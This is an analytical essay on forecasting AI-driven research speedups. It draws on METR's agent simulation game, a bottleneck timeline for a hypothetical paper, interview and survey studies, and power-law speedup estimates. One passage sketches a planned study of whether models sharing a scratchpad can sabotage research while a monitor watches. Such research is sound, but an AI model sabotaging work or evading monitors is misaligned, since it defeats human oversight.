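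The rules made games easier to compare but not necessarily more accurate, because the technology tree was the designers' guess about the future. Gruetzemacher (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draws on 43 games and reports that free-form policy actions, which the rules didn't cover, still made up most of the players' decisions. Facilitators had to judge these actions on the spot from their own background knowledge, and they didn't all rule the same way. Part of the designers' remedy is to have players record any disagreement with the rulings at the end of a game, which gives the facilitator a chance to discover biases and gaps in knowledge.

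METR could do the same in its 35-minute debrief. Doing so would matter more if the game became a monthly event with a different team each time, as Kwa hoped. If Kwa ran every session, the ratings would at least all reflect the same person's idea of what the agent can do, but if each team supplied its own gamemaster, one team might report twice the uplift of another just because its gamemaster was more lenient.

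## What the players' project looked like and where it slowed down

The agent finished most jobs in minutes, so the players in METR's game spent their time deciding what to ask for and making sense of what it produced. Kwa had seen the same pattern in the earlier one-player trials. Researchers often spend days developing an idea before they build anything, but the players had no time for that because the agent implemented each idea as soon as they thought of it. They could instead have a rough working version in a couple of hours and revise it. They spent all their time understanding the results on jobs well within the agent's abilities, and all of it checking the work on jobs near its limit.

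Kwa found that researchers have to plan a project so that very long jobs run overnight, and that only some jobs are suitable, such as optimising a well-defined metric. An agent doing that kind of job can keep the best version it has found so far, so a later mistake need not undo its earlier progress. The need for planning was obvious in the game because each day had a slot for overnight runs, but a real team with such an agent would also have to choose what to run each night.

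The players also ran short of attention. If an agent can build ideas nearly as fast as a player can describe them, there is little reason to build only the best one. Kwa suggests it might be better to build the top three at once, though this makes it harder to stay organised. By the second day, Nate Rush was fully occupied with understanding what the other two players' agents had built. Kwa expects projects to become much harder to manage, even with AI-written dashboards to help people follow them. METR's staff may already be seeing some of this. In a July note, Kwa (2026) gives examples of barely useful code that people at METR now generate but would never have written by hand. One is a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and another is a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

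Tom Cunningham, one of the players, wrote up separate observations. Cunningham imagined writing down some goals, letting the agent draft an output, commenting on the draft, then updating the goals and repeating. The goals were much broader than the instructions people give agents now. Cunningham wanted to ask for a report that was "readable, comprehensive, quantitative, verifiable", rather than for a clickable graph. One sample request was for a table of benchmarks in which a second agent had audited every claim and marked it with a tick or a cross.

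Cunningham left open several problems with this way of working. An agent makes many arbitrary choices, such as which font or software library to use, where most options are equally good but the choices have to be consistent. It also has to store each comment and apply it later, but not too widely. And it needs a way to handle comments that are wrong because the person misunderstood the draft.

Cunningham compared the role to that of a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a research lab, or a partner at the consultancy McKinsey. Both review other people's work, give advice and wait for the next round. Cunningham thinks this is very efficient, but also that many principal investigators have no time to follow detailed statistical arguments, so their students have little incentive to check them and the lab can end up producing superficial papers. Cunningham worried less about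 this with agents, because checking always takes little effort. That is more plausible for a table of sourced claims than for an experiment, where poor decisions may not show in the results.

Cunningham also felt that junior people, who know less about the field, would struggle to contribute. This is one player's impression, and Kwa's own observations don't include it. The rules made this outcome more likely, because the agent wrote like an entry-level employee and could instantly produce the drafts a junior colleague would write. Two simulated days also gave junior people no time to learn the field with the agent's help.

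### Why fast execution exposes waiting

Cunningham very quickly ran into two delays the agent couldn't remove: starting new runs and getting comments from other people. Kwa describes the general problem with three nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent writes and corrects code, which takes minutes. In the middle loop, a researcher studies the results and runs short experiments, which takes hours. The outer loop, which takes days to weeks, consists of peer review, training runs and collecting data from people. A better agent mostly speeds up the inner loop, but the project can't finish without the outer one.

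The slow steps used to matter less because they could happen while somebody was coding. Suppose a researcher asks an AI company for access to an unreleased model on the day coding starts, and the company takes ten days to grant it. If the coding takes two weeks, the access arrives before anyone needs it. If the coding takes three hours, the researcher has to wait for nearly the full ten days. The wait has become the bottleneck, so this stage of the project takes ten days instead of fourteen, even though the coding is more than 100 times faster.

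### A six-week paper with eight hours of agent work

After the game, Kwa sketched a timeline for a future METR paper. The paper would test whether AI models that share a scratchpad can sabotage research while a monitor watches them, both with and without fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose). The players didn't simulate this project, so the durations are Kwa's guesses. These are the steps that determine the finishing date:

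| Step | Who or what sets the pace | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Think of ideas and write the design | Researcher | 2 days |
| Write the code and set up the experiments | Agent | 3 hours |
| Provisional approval | METR's leadership | 2 days |
| Fine-tune public models; wait for access to an unreleased model | Training run and AI company, in parallel | 10 days |
| Analyse the results and draft a report | Agent | 1 hour |
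| Test the unreleased and fine-tuned models | Models being tested | 2 days |
| Read what those models did | Researcher | 2 days |
| Revise the analysis | Agent | 1 hour |
| Write a nearly final version | Researcher with agent | 2 days |
| Internal review | METR's leadership | 5 days |
| Review before publication | AI company | 14 days |
| Respond to comments and polish | Agent | 2 hours |
| Further internal review | METR | 3 days |

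Three shorter jobs take place during the ten-day step. The agent tests the public models for five days, with 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each (a token is a short piece of text). The researcher and agent spend three days repairing a few broken tasks, and contractors spend six days checking a sample of the results.

The agent's steps take seven hours, or about eight with the small jobs it does along the way. The other steps in the table take 42 days, or 1,008 hours, so the project has about 126 hours of wall-clock time for every hour of agent work. An infinitely fast agent would save less than 1% of the total time. The ratio is so high partly because it includes nights and weekends. If only working hours counted, six 40-hour weeks would give a ratio of 30 to 1, and an infinitely fast agent would save about 3%.

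Of the project's 42 days, approval and review take 24, experiments and waiting for access take 12, and the researcher's own steps take 6. If the AI company halved its 14-day review, the paper would come out a week earlier, which is about 20 times as much as an infinitely fast agent could save. Removing one delay can also save no time. If the company granted access to its model immediately, the researcher would still have to wait ten days for the fine-tuning. Even if both became instant, the contractors would still need six days, so the project would be only four days shorter.

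Kwa estimates that the three hours of coding would have taken two weeks or more in 2024. With two weeks of coding and the same other steps, the paper would have taken about 56 days instead of 42, so the faster coding made the project about 1.3 times faster. The gain would be smaller if some of the waiting used to happen during the coding. It would be larger if the analysis and drafting also took much longer in 2024; another week for those would raise it to 1.5 times (63/42). These gains are relative to 2024. The tools of February 2026, the baseline for METR's players, had presumably already shortened those two weeks.

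### How total output can grow faster than any one project

Most of the players nevertheless thought the agent would make them three to five times faster. A 14-day review doesn't fit in two simulated days, so the players could rate only how much work they got done. Researchers can work on something else while they wait for a review.

In Kwa's timeline, the researcher is busy for about 9 of the 42 days with designing, repairing tasks, reading results and writing, not counting time spent answering reviewers. With two weeks of hand coding, the researcher would have been busy for 23 of 56 days. If other projects could fill all the gaps, the researcher would go from one paper every 23 days to one every 9, or 2.6 times as many. Each paper would still take 42 days instead of 56, which is only 1.3 times as fast.

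The number of projects in progress equals the rate at which a researcher finishes them multiplied by how long each one takes. A researcher who used to do one 56-day project at a time, and now wants to finish three times as many at 42 days each, has to keep 3 × 42/56, or 2.25, going at once. Finishing five times as many would require 3.75. That sounds manageable for a researcher, but METR's leaders would have three to five times as many papers to review. Kwa's timeline already gives them ten days of approval and review per paper, though they presumably do other work on those days too.

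Kwa expects people to run several projects in parallel, with agents keeping them informed about each one. Once switching between projects takes too much effort, they will probably put extra work into making each project slightly better. Their output would then improve more in quality than in quantity, so counting papers would understate the gain.

Kwa's July note gives some evidence about how strictly slow steps limit total output. Kwa considers researchers who used to spend half their time coding. If extra code were worthless without a matching increase in their other work, they would need at most twice as much code, because even instant coding would only free enough time to double the other work. But Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. On Kwa's assumptions, the other work therefore can't be a strict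 bottleneck. It could still be a fairly strong one if coding has become about 23 times faster and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it.

The argument assumes that the extra code is worth writing. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

An 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic also provides some evidence from a whole company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. That finding is hard to check from outside because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*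 (2026). The redacted material included the analysis of various bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Still, the finding is compatible with Kwa's timeline. To use its own models, Anthropic doesn't have to ask another company for access or wait two weeks for that company's review. Kwa also expects some organisations to be under enormous competitive pressure to shorten their reviews and speed up their experiments.

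### Ways round the waiting

Cunningham thought agents could ease the bottlenecks by predicting what the slow steps would produce. Every draft report could come with the agent's best guess at the comments particular colleagues would make, the results of a survey or benchmark nobody had run yet, and the reaction on Twitter. The author could read the agent's reasons for each guess and keep revising, then send the report out for review only when real feedback was likely to be as informative as possible.

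One reader doubted that AI would be very good at such predictions, and thought they seemed like basic sanity checking anyway. Kwa replied that agents with enough context were starting to be good at them. Kwa guessed that if an agent could read every document by Beth Barnes, METR's head, and update its instructions whenever Barnes gave real feedback, at least half of its comments would overlap with the real ones. Kwa thought this would be crucial once Barnes had three times as many things going on.

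Even a half overlap would help, because the author could fix the predictable problems and leave Barnes more time for the rest. But the comments an agent fails to predict may well be the ones that would change the project most, and the author would still need actual approval to publish. METR could easily test Kwa's guess by saving the agent's predictions before each review and counting how many of Barnes's comments they matched. The results Newsroom America described in November are a reason for caution. If models could predict METR's objections well, they could presumably have improved their designs for new evaluations until METR's staff found at least one useful. Those models may not have had Barnes's documents, though.

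Kwa uses the term "speculative execution" for both this kind of guessing and starting long experiments before anyone knows whether the project needs them. In the example timeline, the researcher could request model access and start the fine-tuning before METR's leadership approved the project. That would save two days but waste the computing time if the leadership said no. If predicted comments also cut the two internal reviews from eight days to three, the project would take 35 days instead of 42. It would be only 1.2 times faster, and the AI company's review would take up 40% of the schedule. Someone would also have to read the results of each speculative experiment.

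To reduce checking, Kwa proposes that agents should prove their work meets the specification. This would hardly change the date of the sabotage paper, because the researcher repairs the broken tasks while the fine-tuning is running. It could free some of the researcher's nine busy days for other projects, though the reader who had found hidden mistakes in Claude Opus's experiments wasn't sure such proof would be enough in every field.

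### A real research sprint at Microsoft

METR's players never had to read what their agents wrote, because the agents didn't exist. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) reports on a Microsoft study of researchers who did have to. Three teams of four applied AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper about how to track a research idea as it develops and find the gaps in it. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot, and each stage, from ideas to writing, had a hard cutoff. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI's output.

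The observers logged 33 interactions with AI, or about one every nine minutes per team. The teams accepted one output as it was and modified five. For the other 27, the observers recorded no decision. People may have used those outputs without checking them, they may have made decisions privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record the decisions.

All three teams reported trouble absorbing what the AI produced, which Sankaran and Banerjee call a consumption bottleneck. One participant complained of having no time to take in the results and make informed decisions about them. Two teams admitted they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI at all to design its experiment.

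The teams also had trouble combining their work, because each person's conversation with the AI was private. In one team, Claude drafted a summary of the hypothesis with so many unexplained acronyms that the other members struggled to understand it. Another team reported sitting idle while waiting for the people choosing the dataset. These problems resemble Rush's second day in METR's game, when keeping up with the other players' agents was a full-time job. The sprint makes it more believable that people's attention becomes a limit, since this time they were dealing with real output.

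The sprint is weaker evidence about how much AI contributes to the problem. Anyone with 100 minutes to write a paper will skip some checking, and there were no teams without AI for comparison. Nobody scored the papers, so it's also unclear whether the hurried work was bad. A separate AI pipeline wrote a complete draft without human help during the session, but nobody scored that either. The sprint also couldn't test the delays that fill most of Kwa's timeline, because nobody had to wait days for a reviewer, a training run or access to a model.

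When Sankaran and Banerjee asked what the teams would change, all three wanted to go through the stages one at a time instead of working in parallel. None wanted a stronger model. Kwa, by contrast, suggested that researchers with powerful agents pursue several ideas at once. A researcher with weeks of waiting time would have far longer to keep those ideas separate than a team with 100 minutes, but would still have to understand all of them.

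## Replaying a finished project with a hypothetical agent

Participants can replay a finished project one part at a time. Suppose a paper took ten months: two for design, three for coding, four for experiments and one for writing. A participant who thinks the agent would have cut the coding to a week and the writing to three days, and changed nothing else, would estimate a little over six months, which is about 1.6 times as fast.

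### What a known timeline fixes and what it loses

The ten months are a real baseline, which METR's live players didn't have. A replay can also cover a whole project, including the reviews and long experiments that don't fit in two simulated days.

A replay keeps the original steps in their original order, so nobody tries a new way of working, such as saving long jobs for the night. Someone who had the agent at the time might have built three versions at once, or dropped a pilot study that was only worth doing because the full study took so long to code. Leaving out such changes makes the agent look less useful than it would be.

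Hindsight has the opposite effect. Suppose the first four months of a 12-month project went into an approach that failed. An agent that does everything four times as fast would finish the project in three months. But a participant who thinks only of the eight months that led to the result will estimate two months and report a sixfold speedup, in effect assuming the agent would have known in advance which approach would fail.

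People also tend to replay projects that worked out rather than ones they abandoned. Replays therefore tend to leave out the months an agent could save by showing a researcher in a day that an idea is hopeless.

### Five AI researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought interviewed the five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, in March 2024, a year before it published the results. Its scenario was much more extreme than METR's 200-hour agent. Each employee is replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking. Its computing power for experiments keeps growing at the recent rate, and the copies run on separate, additional computing power.

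Each researcher estimated how long a past project would have taken in this scenario and described what would have stopped it from going even faster. For each obstacle, the interviewer asked whether the extra labour could get around it. The researchers then estimated how quickly AI companies as a whole would make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | Speedup of own project | Overall pace of AI progress |
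|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in about 4 months; 10 in 3–4 years |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 in 1–2 |

Forethought summarises the overall pace as 2 to 20 times faster, although Researcher 1's estimate for three years of progress is only 1.5 times.

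These are small gains for 900 times the labour, and most of the researchers saw limited computing power as the main reason. The copies could design an experiment, write the code and analyse the results very quickly, but the experiment would still need time on the machines. One researcher pointed out that there was already a backlog of experiments, so more people thinking of new ones wouldn't produce an enormous speedup.

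The researchers disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same computers. Researcher 5 thought that eliminating bugs would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while Researchers 3 and 4 thought the speedup would be a factor of two to five. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to a factor of ten. One researcher warned that some techniques work only in large models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

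Some of the disagreement may come from the word "bug". It can mean a coding error, but one interviewee also counted running an experiment and then realising the question was misguided. Removing coding errors saves little time in large experiments, because teams have usually found them at a smaller scale. Removing misguided experiments could save much more, but it amounts to giving the agent hindsight.

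The estimates are also not always consistent. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of staff and computers would alone make the entire project 10 to 100 times faster, while Researcher 4 thought it hardly mattered. Researcher 3's figure is also hard to reconcile with a conservative estimate of 8 to 11 times for all the changes combined, though Researcher 3 also saw a chance that the eight-month project would take only two to seven days.

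The interviewees also disagreed about the longer run. Researcher 4's speedup falls from 10 over three years of progress to about 3 over ten years, while the speedups of Researchers 1 and 5 rise. One interviewee expected diminishing returns once the company had used up the readily available improvements, unless it also got more computing power. Another expected a breakthrough comparable to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, within 3 to 10 years, and thought that abundant labour would bring it sooner.

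Forethought thinks its interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly fast AI progress. It also lists problems with the scenario. Real AIs would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A company with so much labour would probably use some of it to get more chips, so computing power wouldn't keep growing at the old rate. Some work, such as building data centres or meeting stakeholders, might still need people.

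Forecasters in another study were more cautious, though they considered a less extreme scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Forecasting experts gave this threefold speedup an 18% chance, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. By contrast, four of Forethought's five interviewees expected at least a threefold speedup over the shortest period they considered.

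### Eight biomedical projects

Biology research has delays that software development doesn't, because cells and animals take time to grow. For *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) surveyed eight senior researchers who had each led or coordinated a study published in a prominent journal. Their projects took 72 months on average. The eight researchers imagined repeating them with an AI that could run whole research cycles with little supervision, using robots for the lab work.

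The survey divided research into nine tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues proposed that the AI would carry out experiments 25 times as fast as people and do the other eight tasks, which are mainly cognitive, 100 times as fast. Respondents judged whether those figures were plausible for their own projects. One respondent skipped the question about experiment design, and another skipped the one about ethics approval.

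| Task | Average months | Proposed speedup | Too high | Plausible | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge synthesis | 2.9 | 100 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 3.8 | 100 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment design | 4.6 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Experiment execution | 19.9 | 25 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 100 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Interpreting results | 5.9 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
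| Writing the manuscript | 7.1 | 100 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Publication | 13.6 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Of the seven who thought 25 was too high for carrying out experiments, five called it a moderate overestimate and two called it a significant one.

The respondents found a hundredfold speedup more believable for ethics approval than for designing an experiment. This may be because everyone in this scenario has the AI, including ethics committees, peer reviewers and journal editors, and the survey's instructions were to assume that institutions would adapt. In METR's game, only METR had the agent.

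This assumption greatly affects the result. The proposed speedups would cut the average project from 72 months to about 1.3, making it 55 times as fast. If publication still took 13.6 months, the project would take almost 15 months and be only about five times as fast. One respondent objected that the speed of peer review and of co-authors' replies "cannot be changed".

Neither calculation leaves any time for biology. To include it, Hebenstreit and colleagues use a simple formula:

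total time = compressible time / acceleration + fixed time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of lab work. Three of the lab months are fixed, for instance because a tumour has to grow. With the proposed speedups, the project takes

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project goes ten times as fast. The three fixed months were about 8% of the original project but are about 83% of the shortened one. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.6 months.

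The result therefore depends more on the fixed time than on the exact speedups. If both speedups were half as large, the project would take 4.2 months. If six months were fixed instead of three, it would take 6.5 months. The respondents' doubts would matter more if the proposed speedups were far too high. If both were ten times smaller, the project would take nine months and be only four times as fast.

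The formula treats the project as a sequence of steps, but real projects have overlapping steps and idle periods. Hebenstreit and colleagues think these two effects partly cancel out. The respondents' timelines were also partly guesswork. They probably knew when their projects began and ended, but they had to divide about six years among nine tasks from memory, and one respondent noted that revisions fell under two of the tasks.

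One project spent 12 months of lab work optimising the wrong thing. The respondent doubted that a faster AI with human-level judgement would have avoided the mistake, and thought an automated lab running around the clock might just waste money faster. If hindsight leads a respondent to leave such a mistake out of the replay, the forecast is further off when the hypothetical agent is only moderately fast. With a speedup of 25, the wasted year takes only about two weeks, so leaving it out hardly matters. With a speedup of 2, which Hebenstreit and colleagues think current AI could achieve, leaving it out would make the replay six months shorter.

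The survey also listed 12 factors that might keep the AI from reaching the proposed speedups. The only one that all eight respondents considered at least a moderate limit was how quickly the scientific community can absorb, verify and build on a much larger volume of findings. Two rated it moderate, four major and two crucial. Five considered the need for human ethical judgement a major limit. Ratings of biological and physical time limits ranged from insignificant to crucial, presumably because some projects depended on living organisms much more than others. Five respondents thought the need for people to set strategic direction was at most a minor limit.

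Hebenstreit and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that all the experts saw the community's assimilation of new tools as a critical bottleneck. Two respondents chose only "moderate", and the question was about findings, not tools. Assimilation is also a strange bottleneck for a replay, because if scientists can't keep up with new papers, their field may advance more slowly, but that wouldn't necessarily delay any single paper.

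### Rating a number or producing one

Forethought's researchers made their own estimates, while the biomedical researchers rated estimates chosen by someone else. A rating shows which way a person disagrees, but not by how much. Two people who think the real speedup would be 60 and 20, respectively, could both call 100 a moderate overestimate. The eight sets of answers therefore can't be converted into new project lengths, even though the survey asked for all the original ones.

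Anchoring may also have pulled the respondents' judgements towards the numbers they saw before answering, which included the proposed speedups and a table of speedups from published research. A biologist who would have guessed 5 unprompted might read about speedups of 100 and more and then decide that 100 is only moderately too high. Nobody answered without seeing the numbers, so the effect can't be measured.

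The numbers came from 20 speedups reported in 16 publications. Only three of the speedups for cognitive work were greater than 50-fold. One came from a system that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors reported taking 10 to 40 hours. That was a single task under favourable conditions, and Hebenstreit and colleagues caution against treating such results as reductions in the length of a whole project.

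Rating a number is quick, and because everyone judges the same figure, it is easy to see which tasks they are most sceptical about. Rating may also be easier for people who have no idea where to start. One respondent expected to be wrong about most of the estimates.

Asking people to produce a number doesn't rule out anchoring either. Forethought's interviewees had just heard that there would be 30 copies of everyone working 30 times as fast, and the interviewer then read out possible efficiency gains they hadn't mentioned. A future survey could ask how many months each task would take with the agent before showing people the published speedups and letting them revise their answers.

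### Imagining a slower company

Both studies ask people to imagine far more help than they have ever had. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, start by asking readers to imagine having less. They compare three hypothetical AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
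| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has hired quickly | Among the 100 best in the world |

All three companies have the same total computing power. SlowCorp's week represents a year in which everyone thinks 50 times more slowly, and AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a year in which AI researchers think 50 times faster.

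Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Greenblatt argues that if losing that much labour makes progress at least ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it at least about ten times faster. Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp is 20 times faster. That matches the top of Forethought's range, but AutomatedCorp has better researchers and 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp, compared with 900 times in Forethought's scenario.

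The exercise mainly tests whether your views are consistent. Expecting little from automation is reasonable if you think SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp. But if you think SlowCorp would do far worse and AutomatedCorp would be barely faster than NormalCorp, your view needs a reason why extra labour stops being useful at about the level companies have now.

One possible explanation is that people need time to get started, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Another is that large teams are harder to coordinate. Greenblatt allows for this by making SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger. SlowCorp is also hard to picture because it has 625,000 advanced chips per researcher during its week. A company that had always worked like that would have organised its research very differently, so readers who imagine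 a present-day company suddenly losing most of its staff may exaggerate how badly SlowCorp would do.

Computing power is another possible explanation. Greenblatt compares it to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would shrink the harvest a lot but a hundred times more wouldn't help much. If AI companies already have about the right balance of staff and chips, losing staff could hurt more than gaining them would help. Greenblatt doubts this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without making either staff or chips useless.

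One reader of *Slow corporations* replied that the real limit might be how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. That number didn't grow ten-million-fold, because the models grew too. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many more experiments near that size. The reader thought this could work, but doubted that researchers could have developed human-feedback training or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. One of Forethought's interviewees had raised a similar concern.

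The available data don't settle whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so extra researchers can partly make up for having too few chips. When they account for the growing size of the best models, the two become complements, so extra researchers achieve much less without extra chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats both human labour and computing power for experiments as possible bottlenecks.

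## From participants' ratings to a forecast

Kwa also described the players' rating of three to five as doing one to two weeks of work in the two simulated days. Kwa didn't publish the individual ratings and attributed the range to "most" of the three players, which may mean only two.

The two versions of the rating differ slightly. One to two weeks is five to ten working days, so doing that much work in two days is an uplift of 2.5 to 5. The uplift also depends on how long the players took a simulated day to be. If a normal week is 40 hours, doing one to two weeks of work is an uplift of 2 to 4 if it takes 20 hours, the figure in Kwa's summary of the rules, but 2.9 to 5.7 if it takes 14 hours, the figure in the schedule.

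Two players also rated the game itself 9 out of 10, and the third gave it "11/10". Their enjoyment is a good reason to run the game again, but it isn't evidence about uplift.

### What the rating counts

An agent's uplift can vary widely depending on what you count. For Kwa's six-week paper, the uplift over 2024 was more than 100 for coding, up to 2.6 for the number of papers a researcher finishes, and 1.3 for the speed of each paper. "One to two weeks of work" fits total output best.

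Value can grow more slowly than output. Kwa suggested that a team with fast agents might build its top three ideas instead of only the best one. If the best idea is worth 10 points, the second 6 and the third 4, building all three triples the output but only doubles the value. One player might call that an uplift of 3 and another an uplift of 2.

Eight times as much code does not mean an uplift of 8 either. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa concluded from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code only that coding agents had given individual researchers an uplift of more than 2.

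### The speedup exponent

Kwa used the bottom of the players' range to estimate how speed grows with time horizon. Suppose the relationship is a power law:

speedup = (H / H₀)^b

Here H is the agent's time horizon, H₀ is the horizon of the baseline tools and b is the speedup exponent. If b were 1, doubling the horizon would double the speed. If b were 0, longer horizons wouldn't help at all. The imaginary agent's horizon was about 17 times as long as the baseline, so an uplift of 3 gives

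b = ln 3 / ln 17 = 1.10 / 2.83 = 0.39

An uplift of 5, the top of the range, gives an exponent of ln 5 / ln 17, or 0.57. Each doubling of the horizon then makes the work about 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for an exponent of 0.39.

The gap between the two exponents matters more in longer-range forecasts. For an agent with a 2,000-hour horizon, roughly a working year, the lower exponent predicts an uplift of about 7 and the higher one about 18. These forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.7 for the players' estimates. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's November figures suggest, the speed of METR's work would double about every nine months with the lower exponent and every six with the higher one.

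Both calculations treat the baseline horizon as exactly 12 hours, although METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such wide intervals are normal for recent models. In January, METR estimated the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The table shows how the choice of baseline changes the exponent and the forecast.

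| Baseline horizon | Exponent if uplift is 3 | Exponent if uplift is 5 | Uplift forecast at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 0.30 | 0.44 | 6 to 14 |
| 12 hours | 0.39 | 0.57 | 7 to 18 |
| 66 hours | 0.99 | 1.45 | 29 to about 140 |

With a baseline of 66 hours, the 200-hour agent's horizon is only three times as long, so an uplift of 3 means that speed rises almost in proportion to the horizon. Smaller choices in the analysis have much less effect. For example, METR found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers 50% horizons by 10–15%, which would reduce Kwa's exponent by only 0.01 or 0.02.

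The table may exaggerate the uncertainty, depending on what the players pictured. They had used Opus 4.6, but they knew the imaginary agent only from a description. If they pictured something 17 times better than Opus 4.6, the ratio in the formula is 17 whatever the model's true horizon was, but if they pictured an agent that could do five weeks of somebody's work, the ratio depends heavily on that horizon. It's unclear from Kwa's account which they pictured, and it may have varied between players.

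The ratio can also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, they are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, far less than the 33-fold gap Naam calculated at 80% success. A constant gap would cancel out of the formula because it would multiply both horizons equally. But if the gap on easy-to-check tasks grew fivefold between the baseline and the new agent, the ratio on those tasks would be 85 instead of 17, and an uplift of 3 would give an exponent of 0.25.

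### Why one comparison can't establish a power law

The players' rating is the game's only data point, because the baseline has an uplift of 1 by definition. A formula with one adjustable number will always fit that point perfectly, but many other curves fit it too.

For example, each doubling of the horizon might add a fixed amount to the uplift instead of multiplying it. If the uplift is 3 for the 200-hour agent, such a curve gives only 4.6 for a 2,000-hour agent, compared with 7 for the power law. Or a quarter of the players' February 2026 work might be impossible for any agent to speed up. Then the uplift could never reach 4, and a 200-hour agent would already deliver most of the possible gain.

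A power law also gives strange results for weaker agents. Suppose the tools of February 2026 made METR's staff twice as fast as with no AI. With an exponent of 0.39, a model with GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes would then have made them only 5% faster than with no AI, and anything much weaker would have slowed them down. People can ignore a tool that doesn't help, so the power law can hold over only part of the range at best.

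A second game with a different agent could help distinguish between the two curves. For the 50-hour agent Kwa wanted to try next, the power law predicts an uplift of 1.7 and the curve with fixed additions predicts 2.0, a difference too small to detect with three players who disagree by a factor of 1.7. A 2,000-hour agent would separate the curves better, but the players would have to imagine something even further from their experience.

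### Thinking power is a different input

The same arithmetic applies to the Forethought interviews, in which researchers expected that 900 times as much thinking would speed up AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Dividing ln 2 and ln 20 by ln 900 gives exponents of 0.10 and 0.44.

These aren't comparable with Kwa's 0.39 and 0.57, because the 900 is an amount of labour and Kwa's 17 is a ratio of task lengths. Kwa's agent did about 12 human hours of work per hour, so 75 copies of it would do 900 with no change in the time horizon. Putting 900 into Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 14, well within Forethought's range, but that match isn't evidence that the studies agree.

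The outcomes also differ. METR's players rated their own output, while Forethought's interviewees estimated the pace of AI progress at a company with limited computing power for experiments. To convert one exponent into the other, you'd need to know how much useful labour an agent of a given horizon adds and how far extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers to the second question from two versions of the same analysis.

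Some models of AI progress separate these quantities. Davidson and Houlden, who model how fast AI software would improve once AI does all the research, use one parameter for the initial speedup from automation and another for the diminishing returns to having more researchers work in parallel. An AI-research version of METR's game would mainly help estimate the initial speedup.

### Where a rating would enter a model of AI progress

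Kwa had published a small model of this kind a month before the account of the game appeared. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, a more detailed model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Its central formula is

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

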